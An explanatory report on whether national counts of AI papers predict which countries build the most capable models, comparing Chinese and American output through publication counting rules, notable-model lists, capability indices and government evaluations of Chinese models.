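# Do national counts of AI papers predict which countries build the most capable AI?

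## What do paper counts and frontier capability measure, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

A country's AI paper count is the number, or world share, of AI publications whose authors work at institutions in that country. The OECD and Stanford University, among others, publish these counts, and people often read them as a sign of national strength in AI. Frontier capability is how well the best AI models available at a given date perform across a wide range of tasks. China currently publishes more AI papers than any other country, but American companies have built the most capable models. Whether paper counts still help identify who can build such models depends on what each measure records and on what "predict" means.

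### How a paper gets a country

Databases assign papers to countries by where their authors work, not by nationality, so a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in California adds to the American count. When a paper's authors work in different countries, whoever compiles the statistics has to choose a rule for counting it.

Whole counting gives a full credit to every country with at least one author on a paper. Fractional counting divides one credit equally among the authors, so if a paper has A authors and a of them work in a given country, that country earns a/A. For example, suppose a paper has six authors, four at US institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. Under whole counting, the United States, China and France get 1 each, for a total of three credits. Under fractional counting, the United States gets 4/6, and China and France get 1/6 each. This example comes from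 the OECD's methodological note *OpenAlex*, which shares its name with the open database of over 245 million publications behind the OECD's figures.

On this paper, France ties with the United States under whole counting but gets a quarter of the American credit under fractional counting. Whole counting therefore favors countries whose researchers often join large foreign teams. The US National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) uses fractional counts for a country's output, to avoid counting joint papers twice, and whole counts for international collaboration, to show how often a country takes part. The board warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

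That warning matters for AI because the best-known sources count papers differently. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* and Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) use whole counting, so a paper by American and Japanese authors counts once for each country. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting. Two tables can therefore give the same country quite different shares without either being wrong.

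Neither counting rule helps when an author's workplace is unknown. According to the OECD's *OpenAlex* note, the database has authors' affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, so a national share based on it describes roughly half of the literature. If the other half has a different national mix, the share is wrong by an amount that can't be calculated from the data. Known affiliations can also mislead, since an author may hold an honorary post or may have moved since doing the work. Hung points out that fractional counting does not fully settle how to credit a researcher with posts in both the United States and China; the result depends on how the database has processed that record.

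Compilers also have to decide which papers are about AI. The OECD includes a paper on speech recognition or computer vision only if OpenAlex also classifies it under artificial intelligence or machine learning, so its total is conservative. Stanford HAI runs its own automatic classifier on titles and abstracts and covers English-language work. The National Science Board uses a database that requires an English title and abstract, so it expects its figures to understate Chinese and Japanese research. The board also excludes journals and conference proceedings that lack substantive peer review. Across all the sciences, this removed about 7% of China's articles and 13% of India's between 2008 and 2023.

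Every paper left after such filtering counts equally, whether the whole field adopts its method or nobody reads it. Some people who compile these counts therefore include only highly cited papers, but that is a separate indicator from the plain count and measures attention.

### What makes a model a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. The label is temporary, since a model that led the field in 2023 is well behind the leaders of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a widely used database of AI models, instead defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Defining the frontier by capability is safer for testing what predicts it, because Epoch AI's definition guarantees that computing power will explain which models are at the frontier, so paper counts can't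 be compared with it fairly.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

AI papers mostly contain ideas, and better ideas drive algorithmic progress, which means methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3 to 60 times less compute each year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times from a 2024 study. If a given level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a year later it would take about 3.3 × 10^25 at a rate of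 3 and about 1.7 × 10^24 at a rate of 60, a twentyfold difference.

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, which takes extra compute each time it is used. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known model that is both.

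Capability is harder to measure than paper output. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, but no single benchmark covers everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes performance as "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel at graduate-level science questions and fail at something basic. Scores can also be too high when test questions have leaked into the training data. A ranking of countries by their best model therefore has a margin of error, though these problems are unlikely to fully explain a large, persistent gap across many benchmarks.

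Because of these difficulties, many comparisons use the number of notable models instead. A notable model is one that Epoch AI lists because it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, had historical importance or met a similar test, such as a training cost above $1 million. Epoch AI gives the citation threshold as over 5,000 in its inclusion criteria but over 1,000 in the shorter description it publishes with the data. The list is an imperfect substitute for capability because a model can qualify through citations to the paper about it, so part of the list already measures publishing success. Stanford HAI also uses whole counting to assign models to countries, crediting a model to every country where at least one author of the introducing paper works.

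A country's paper count is a sum over thousands of research groups, but its position at the frontier is a maximum, set by its single best model and usually by one company. Ten thousand more papers may therefore leave that position unchanged, even though a single release could raise it overnight.

### From funding to models

Paper counts might predict capability because the research that produces papers also trains researchers and yields new methods, which laboratories then use to build better models. Governments and companies fund this research, and universities enrol the students who write papers with their supervisors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2023) argued similarly that research breakthroughs and the ability to retain talent are crucial to the most important technologies. The institute tracks the most-cited tenth of papers in dozens of fields. Its 2026 update, The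 Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, treats these papers as a measure of a country's research effort and an indicator of its future technological level, not its current one. The update also traces China's research gains to funding decisions made years earlier. If this account is right, research could take many years to affect models, because a doctorate alone takes several. Comparing papers and models from the same year could therefore miss a real effect.

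Each link can fail. For example, money may produce more papers without adding much skill. If a university pays or promotes staff by the number of articles they publish, that number will go up whether or not the research gets better.

A country's paper count includes work by researchers who have since moved abroad. A student who publishes in Beijing and then takes a job in San Francisco adds to China's count but brings their skills to an American company. Such moves seem to be getting rarer. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, although the country still has more AI talent than any other.

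Methods cross borders more easily than people do, because a laboratory anywhere can use a published idea. The authors' country gets credit for the paper, but the gain goes to whoever has the chips and engineers to exploit it. Companies also find better methods and keep them secret, which improves their models without adding to any paper count. This secrecy is a serious concern because companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

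Building a model also takes more than research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to frontier progress: compute, algorithms and data. Papers bear most directly on algorithms. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most universities can't afford, however good their researchers are.

A developer can also skip part of the chain through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This lets a follower gain capability without first doing the research behind it. Because the follower needs a stronger model to copy from, distillation can narrow the gap but cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

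Finally, paper counts and model capability could rise together even if the papers don't improve the models. A large, rich country can afford both more research and better models. Successful AI companies also draw students and grants into the field, and those students write papers, so better models can lead to more papers.

### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that paper counts predict frontier capability could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. Later sections test each of them.

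The weakest claim is that countries with more papers have better models now, which can be checked by comparing countries on both measures at a single point in time. It could easily be true for reasons such as population, since a country of 300 million people will tend to have higher totals than a country of 5 million on almost anything.

A stronger claim concerns timing: a rise in a country's papers comes before a rise in its capability. This is what people mean when they call papers a leading indicator, as Hung does. Statisticians have a standard tool for the purpose, the Granger test. One first forecasts this year's capability from capability in earlier years, then adds earlier paper counts and checks whether the forecast improves:

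capability this year = a + b × capability last year + c × papers last year + error

If c is clearly positive, past paper counts improve a forecast based on past capability, and if c is indistinguishable from zero, they add nothing. Hung, who applies the test to countries' publication shares, notes that even a positive result establishes only association and order in time, not cause. The test also needs many years of data, which do not yet exist for general-purpose frontier models.

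A third version of the question is whether paper counts improve a forecast that already includes how many chips a country's companies own and how much they spend. They may not, but research could still matter. If a strong research base attracts investors who pay for the chips, paper counts would add nothing to the forecast, even though research contributed a good deal through that investment.

The most demanding claim is that paper counts identify which country leads, not just which countries are competitive. A high overall correlation does not establish this. The Spearman rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If twenty countries were ranked by papers and again by their best model, and the two lists differed only in that first and second place were swapped, the correlation would be 1 − (6 × 2)/(20 × 399), or about 0.998. That is nearly perfect by the usual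 standards, even though the country with the most papers would not have the best model.

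## How far do national counts of papers and of notable models disagree?

China published more than twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2024, but the United States produced five notable models for every three from China in 2025. Both comparisons come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, whose publication charts end in 2024. Stanford HAI later raised its model counts, so the table gives both versions.

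| | Share of all AI papers, 2024 | Share of papers with a known country | Notable models, 2025 (first version) | Notable models, 2025 (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29.2% | 30 | 35 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18.2% | 2 | 2 |
| India | 7.6% | 12.4% | none charted | none charted |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.0% | 50 | 59 |
| South Korea | not charted | not charted | 5 | 8 |

The largest category in the Index's publication chart is "unknown", which covers the 39.3% of 2024 papers whose authors have no usable affiliation in the database. The second column of the table excludes those papers by dividing each share by the remaining 60.75%, which raises China's share to about 29% and the United States' to 12%.

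One way to combine the two measures is to ask how many notable models a country has for each percentage point of papers:

United States: 50 ÷ 7.29 = 6.9
China: 30 ÷ 17.76 = 1.7

The American figure is about four times the Chinese one. Leaving out the unknown papers doesn't change that ratio, because it scales both countries' shares by the same factor. The ratio equals the American lead in models (1.67) multiplied by the Chinese lead in papers (2.44), so it changes in proportion to either number.

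The two counts also disagree outside China. Europe has one and a half times as many papers as the United States but only two notable models, one British and one French. India has slightly more papers than the United States but doesn't appear in the model chart. South Korea comes third in models, but the Index's publication chart doesn't show its papers separately. The United States has unusually many models for its number of papers, but China also has about nine times as many notable models per percentage point of papers as Europe.

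### Why there are two sets of model counts

The Index takes its models from Epoch AI's database, which keeps growing. The Index's first version, published on April 13, 2026, used a copy from February 12. Ten days after publication, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced that Stanford HAI would raise the Korean count from five to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The ministry had asked for further checks because some models were missing, DigitalToday (2026) reported. Five of the eight came from a government project to develop home-grown models.

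The revised edition of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* uses a copy of the database from April 22. It reports 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. The Index's web page now gives the same American and Chinese totals.

Newly added models probably explain only part of the change. The worldwide total rose by seven, from 95 to 102, but the country totals in the Index's chart rose by 18: nine for the United States, five for China, three for South Korea and one for Singapore. A model with authors in two countries counts once for each, but seven extra models are unlikely to account for all 18. Someone probably also filled in or corrected the countries of models already on the list.

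The revision barely affects the comparison between the United States and China. The ratio of American to Chinese models goes from 1.67 to 1.69, and the American advantage in models per percentage point of papers stays at about four to one. The revision matters more for trends. The Index's chart of models by access type has 98 models for 2024. Compared with that figure, the first version of the 2025 count showed a small fall, and the revised version shows a small rise. Ten weeks of updates reversed the direction of change, so counts for the most recent year are provisional.

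### What the papers of unknown country could change

Removing the unknown papers assumes that they have the same national mix as the rest. To drop that assumption, suppose that a fraction u of the unknown papers is really American and a fraction c is really Chinese. The American advantage in models per point of papers then becomes:

1.67 × (17.76 + 39.25c) ÷ (7.29 + 39.25u)

The US advantage would be 13 to 1 if every paper of unknown origin were Chinese, but about 0.6 to 1, which puts China ahead, if every one were American. The data alone are therefore consistent with a wide range of results, but putting China ahead takes an extreme assumption. Even if none of the papers of unknown origin were Chinese, 57% of them would have to be American for the two countries to be level. If China had written 29% of them, the same as its share of the papers of known origin, the United States would keep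 an advantage even if it had written all the rest.

China's lead in papers is less secure than that. The United States would overtake China if the American share of papers whose country is unknown exceeded the Chinese share by 27 percentage points, for example with 40% against 13%. That gap would be larger than China's 17-point lead among papers with a known country.

Stanford HAI lists several reasons why a paper may have no country recorded: authors leave out their institution or write it in a form the database can't read, document types are inconsistent, or an author has published too little for the database to infer a workplace from earlier papers. None of these problems is obviously more common in one country, though they may not be evenly spread.

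Missing country labels may have lowered the American share of papers. The share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, probably because the database's coverage changed. In the same year, the American share of papers fell by 3 percentage points, while the American share of citations hardly moved, going from 13.0% to 12.6%. If missing labels explained the whole 3-point fall, the American advantage in models per percentage point of papers would be about 2.9 instead of 4.1, which is still a large mismatch.

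### Other databases also put China first

Dimensions, a database owned by the research technology company Digital Science, has its own records, so it offers a better check than rearranging the same data. For 2024, it lists 23,695 AI papers from China, 6,378 from the United States, 10,055 from the European Union, 2,747 from the United Kingdom and just over 57,000 worldwide. These figures come from a *Science* news article quoted in the blog post *China tops the world in artificial intelligence publications, database analysis reveals. Really!* (2025).

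On these numbers, China publishes 3.7 times as many AI papers as the United States, and the American advantage in notable models per paper rises to about six to one. China's output also exceeds that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined by almost a quarter. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), Digital Science's own announcement, more cautiously describes China as having matched the three combined.

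Databases differ widely in how many AI papers they count, mostly because they define the field differently. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, more than four times the Dimensions total. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports that a white paper from Fudan University, the Shanghai Institute of Scientific Intelligence and a Springer Nature unit credits China alone with 273,900. That is more than eleven times the Chinese figure in Dimensions, so an absolute number of Chinese AI papers means little unless the database is named.

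The shares vary much less. The white paper gives China 29% of the world total, which happens to match Stanford HAI's figure when papers with no known country are excluded, and the Dimensions counts imply about 41%. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* also excludes those papers and uses the same open database as Stanford HAI, but with the database's built-in AI category. It finds that China's share for 2025 is roughly twice the American share. Combined with Stanford HAI's model counts, the estimates from Poleg, Stanford HAI and Dimensions imply that the United States produces three to six times as many notable models per paper as China.

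Stanford HAI's figures probably understate the mismatch because they cover only English-language papers. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) uses a dataset from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that also includes papers in Chinese. Adding those papers can only raise China's count relative to the American one.

By the white paper's count, China has ranked first in AI papers every year since 2018. Hung (2025), who splits the credit for joint papers, finds that the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% in 2000 to under 25% in 2025. The United States still produced more notable models than China in 2025, after China had led in papers for seven years.

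### Companies build the models, universities write the papers

National paper counts mainly measure university research, while national model counts almost entirely measure company releases. Universities wrote 68.1% of the AI papers of 2024, and companies wrote 11.5%. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies made 91.6%, while universities made one on their own and five more with companies.

A rough estimate suggests that counting only company papers would narrow the mismatch between China and the United States but not remove it. Companies produce 24.6% of American papers and 18% of Chinese papers, and government institutions produce another quarter of China's. Multiplying the company percentages by each country's share of all papers puts China's company papers at about 3.2% of the world total and those of the United States at about 1.8%, so China would still be well ahead. The estimate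 is shaky because both national percentages are well above the 11.5% for the world as a whole, and the two charts may not use the same base.

OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) produced 44% of the world's notable models in 2025. Anthropic had seven and xAI five. If all the models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI count as American, those four companies account for 43 of the country's 50. China's 30 are more spread out. DeepSeek and Tsinghua University follow Alibaba with four each, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai have three each.

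Without OpenAI, the United States would have had 31 notable models, about as many as China, so one company's release schedule can create or erase most of a national lead. By contrast, OpenAI could have published nothing in 2024 without visibly changing the US count of AI papers, which Stanford HAI put at roughly 19,000.

Over a longer period, the difference between the two countries is also clearest among companies. Since 2014, Google has produced 191 notable models, Meta 86 and OpenAI 59, while Alibaba, the leading Chinese company, has produced 25. Among universities, China's leader, Tsinghua, is tied with Stanford at 26, one ahead of Carnegie Mellon.

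### Weaknesses of the notable-model count

All of this depends on how well a count of notable models measures a country's ability to build AI. Epoch AI's staff compile the list by hand. Their criteria, given in *Inclusion*, include citations, training cost, state-of-the-art performance, historical importance and having over a million monthly users. Staff can also add any other model they judge equally notable.

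Publications also matter outside the citation route. State-of-the-art performance normally means a top score on a recognized benchmark, and a benchmark can qualify through 100 citations, a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, or ten submissions from at least three research groups. Citations in later work may also be evidence of historical significance. Epoch AI finds many models by reading literature reviews, conference proceedings and the bibliographies of notable papers. A country whose researchers publish a lot and get cited therefore has a better chance of appearing on the list.

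This circularity should make the two measures agree more than they otherwise would, so it can't explain why they disagree and may hide part of the disagreement. Its effect on the 2025 figures is probably small, because few models could have collected 5,000 citations within a year or so. The effect could be considerable for older models, which have had more time to be cited. A comparison of papers with notable models over many years should therefore show some correlation that comes purely from how Epoch AI built the list.

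Spending matters more for recent models. A model qualifies on cost if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A country with many companies that can afford that much training will have many notable models even if none of the models is especially good, so the American lead partly reflects how much American companies spend.

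Whole counting also inflates the country totals, since a model with nine American authors and one Chinese author adds one to each country's total. In the revised figures, the totals for the countries shown add up to 107, but there are only 102 models. Double counting on that scale can't explain a gap of 24 between the United States and China.

Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem, since they are unlikely to affect all countries equally. Epoch AI describes its list as non-exhaustive and finds new models through a weekly automated Google search and additions by staff. It adds prominent releases within days, but lesser-known ones can take months. South Korea's missing models came to light because a ministry complained, and that ministry has a stake in the result. In August 2026 it announced that the latest models from all four teams in its national project had made Epoch AI's list, and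 presented this as evidence of world-class competitiveness, according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. Where governments pay less attention to the list, models may be missing without anyone having reported it.

If the list missed Chinese models at the same rate as it first missed South Korean ones, and nobody has added them since, including them would raise China's revised total from 35 to 56, nearly level with the American 59. The United States would still have about 2.6 times as many notable models as China relative to its number of papers. China would need about 144 notable models to match the American ratio, more than the revised list has for the whole world. Missing entries could plausibly explain the American lead in models, but not the mismatch between models and papers.

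The most important weakness is that every model on the list counts as one. A general-purpose model that outperforms all its rivals adds no more to a country's total than GraphCast, a weather model that Epoch AI includes because it beat other forecasting systems. Epoch AI may also include a model because it is unusually cheap to run for its level of performance, even if other models perform better. A company that releases many models also adds more to the count than one that puts the same effort into a single model. The most capable model in the world could therefore be its country's only entry on the list, far ahead of every model from a country with 30 entries, so comparing countries' best models requires capability scores.

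## How far behind the best American models are Chinese ones?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese model was probably three to five months behind the best publicly available American models. Other estimates from the past year range from a few weeks to about eight months, mainly because they use different tests or define the gap differently.

Capability lag is the number of months between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Measuring it requires a scale for comparing models from different years. An individual benchmark is useful for this only briefly, because the best models soon get nearly every question right.

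### How benchmark scores become months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general capability scale, gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

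expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and hard benchmarks can still separate the leading models when easy ones no longer do. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

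Epoch AI estimates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model available and working out how long ago the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

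That was still true in the newer scores that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, 2026, where each new record on the index came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Epoch AI's earlier data credit Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. China published the most AI papers throughout these years but never held the record, so paper counts fail the most demanding test, identifying the leading country.

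### The gap before and after DeepSeek-R1

The September scores also show how long China took to pass each American record. The table covers every American model that raised the record by at least two points, starting with GPT-4.

| American model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to score higher | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 |
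| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | none by September 1, 2026 | over 5 |
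| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | none by September 1, 2026 | over 4 |

Epoch AI's own figure for the lag behind GPT-4 is 14 months, because it counts near-ties and used an earlier set of scores. Chinese models have passed six of the records set after GPT-4, taking four to nine months each and seven on average.

DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the best American model than any other Chinese model. It scored 139.7 when it was released on January 20, 2025, three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier. But the gap did not narrow steadily after R1. OpenAI released o3 in April, and no Chinese model passed it for more than nine months. Much of the narrowing had also happened before R1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4o in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o's release, and DeepSeek-V3 passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet that December, six months after Sonnet's release.

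The gap has narrowed again since the end of 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, China's best model when it came out that December, could not match o3, which was then seven and a half months old. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, scored 157.3, above GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and below GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5.

American companies passed Kimi K3's level between those two releases, so it lagged them by 4.4 to 5.3 months. In July, scaling01 got the same range from a preliminary score about two points lower. The ranges match partly by luck, because that score fell between the same two American models.

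The true uncertainty is wider. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores were exact, the model would have been seven to eight months behind at the bottom of that interval and three to four months behind at the top. But the American scores are also uncertain, because Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than two points between the dataset used for Epoch AI's spring analysis and the September dataset. That increase equals about two months of progress at the current pace, so differences of a month or two between estimates mean little.

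### Why one gap can be four, six or seven months

The most widely quoted figure for early 2026 is four months. It comes from an Epoch AI analysis that compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones each day from January 1 to May 28. The open-weight models were behind by an average of 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Eight points is a lot for four months. The Epoch AI data show the frontier rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace:

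8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can so count as having caught up when it is very probably worse. If the open-weight model's central score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. The remaining month probably comes from comparing models with a smooth trend line instead of with actual releases, which come in steps.

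None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. The newest American model that an open-weight model might plausibly equal is four months older than it, while the newest one it probably beats is six months older.

Comparing open and closed models is also an imperfect substitute for comparing China and the United States. It works fairly well because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's servers, and some American companies release open-weight models.

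A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year. In May 2024, when the lag peaked at 14 months, DeepSeek-V2 was just three points below the American leader, because the best American models had barely improved in a year. Two years later, the gap had grown to eight points when Qwen3.7-Max came out, even though that model had just passed a record only six months old. Part of the fall in the lag from 14 months to about five therefore reflects faster American progress, because the same gap in points now corresponds to fewer months.

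### What a 2.7% gap means

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports a much smaller-sounding gap of 2.7%. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

Arena scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players gives the probability that one beats the other:

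chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

Excluding ties, voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. This advantage is real but small, and a user might not notice it in a handful of conversations.

The percentage has no meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. The gap would be 1.6% if Arena added 1,000 points to every score and 8.4% if it subtracted 1,000, but either way the leader would still win 56% of the time. The ECI has the same problem. GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, so by this arithmetic more than three years of progress is an improvement of 29%.

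Percentages from other sources don't fit together either. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The AI Index found a gap of 2.7% during those same 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". A series like Bloomberg Intelligence's can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking if its method stays the same, but the figures of 2.7%, 6% and 3% aren't good evidence that the gap widened and then narrowed.

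Arena is also a limited test of the frontier because voters mostly judge answers they can assess themselves, and two strong models may both do well on ordinary requests. The models can therefore receive similar votes even if one is much better at tasks that few voters set.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on April 24, 2026. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

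CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory than the ECI and applies it to individual tasks. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

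The gap varied widely between benchmarks. On problems from a Princeton mathematics competition for high-school students, both models scored 96%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 led by 96% to 90%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built to test whether models can rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 led by 78% to 44%.

DeepSeek's own technical report suggests a smaller gap than the eight months CAISI found. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. Private tests also prevent developers from getting a high score by tuning a model to the test. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on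 private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for public ones.

CAISI has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind, since its duties, according to NIST, include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But bias is unlikely to explain its figure for V4 Pro, because the ECI, a private research group's index that CAISI doesn't control, gives almost the same result. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI, below GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old.

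A better objection is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was probably not China's best model. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored almost two points higher on the ECI and was five to six months behind the best American models. The two models' confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that Kimi K2.6 was better. Still, an estimate for China should use the best model from any Chinese company, and by 2026 that was often not DeepSeek's.

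CAISI's later work supports a somewhat shorter lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released on June 16, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark. In November 2025, CAISI had similarly described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American models.

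### Kimi K3 and the case that the gap has closed

Kimi K3 is the best evidence for the claim in an Associated Press headline that "China closes the technology gap with the U.S." (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). The risk analysis company RANE (2026) reported that the model came third, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the testing company Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 also tied GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking and came first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites).

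Scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers set the weights by hand. Scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. That seems right, though someone choosing a model for office work or web design could reasonably care more about the Artificial Analysis index.

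In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks test vision or agent tasks and that none covers cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

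Cybersecurity was another weak area. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model together a week after its announcement. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had managed six and seven. In a separate test with 41 real browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

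These results cover only one field, so they don't give an overall lag, but they do show why both sides of the argument can cite real evidence. Chinese models have roughly caught up in web design, some coding and ordinary conversation, where developers can measure progress on public tests and users see the results. They remain months behind on the hardest mathematics, cyberattacks and software tasks they can't have been trained on. "Effectively closed" fairly describes only the first group. For general capability, a lag of several months fits the evidence better, since American models have held every ECI record and Chinese ones have taken at least four months to pass each major record.

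### Where things stood in December 2026

Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

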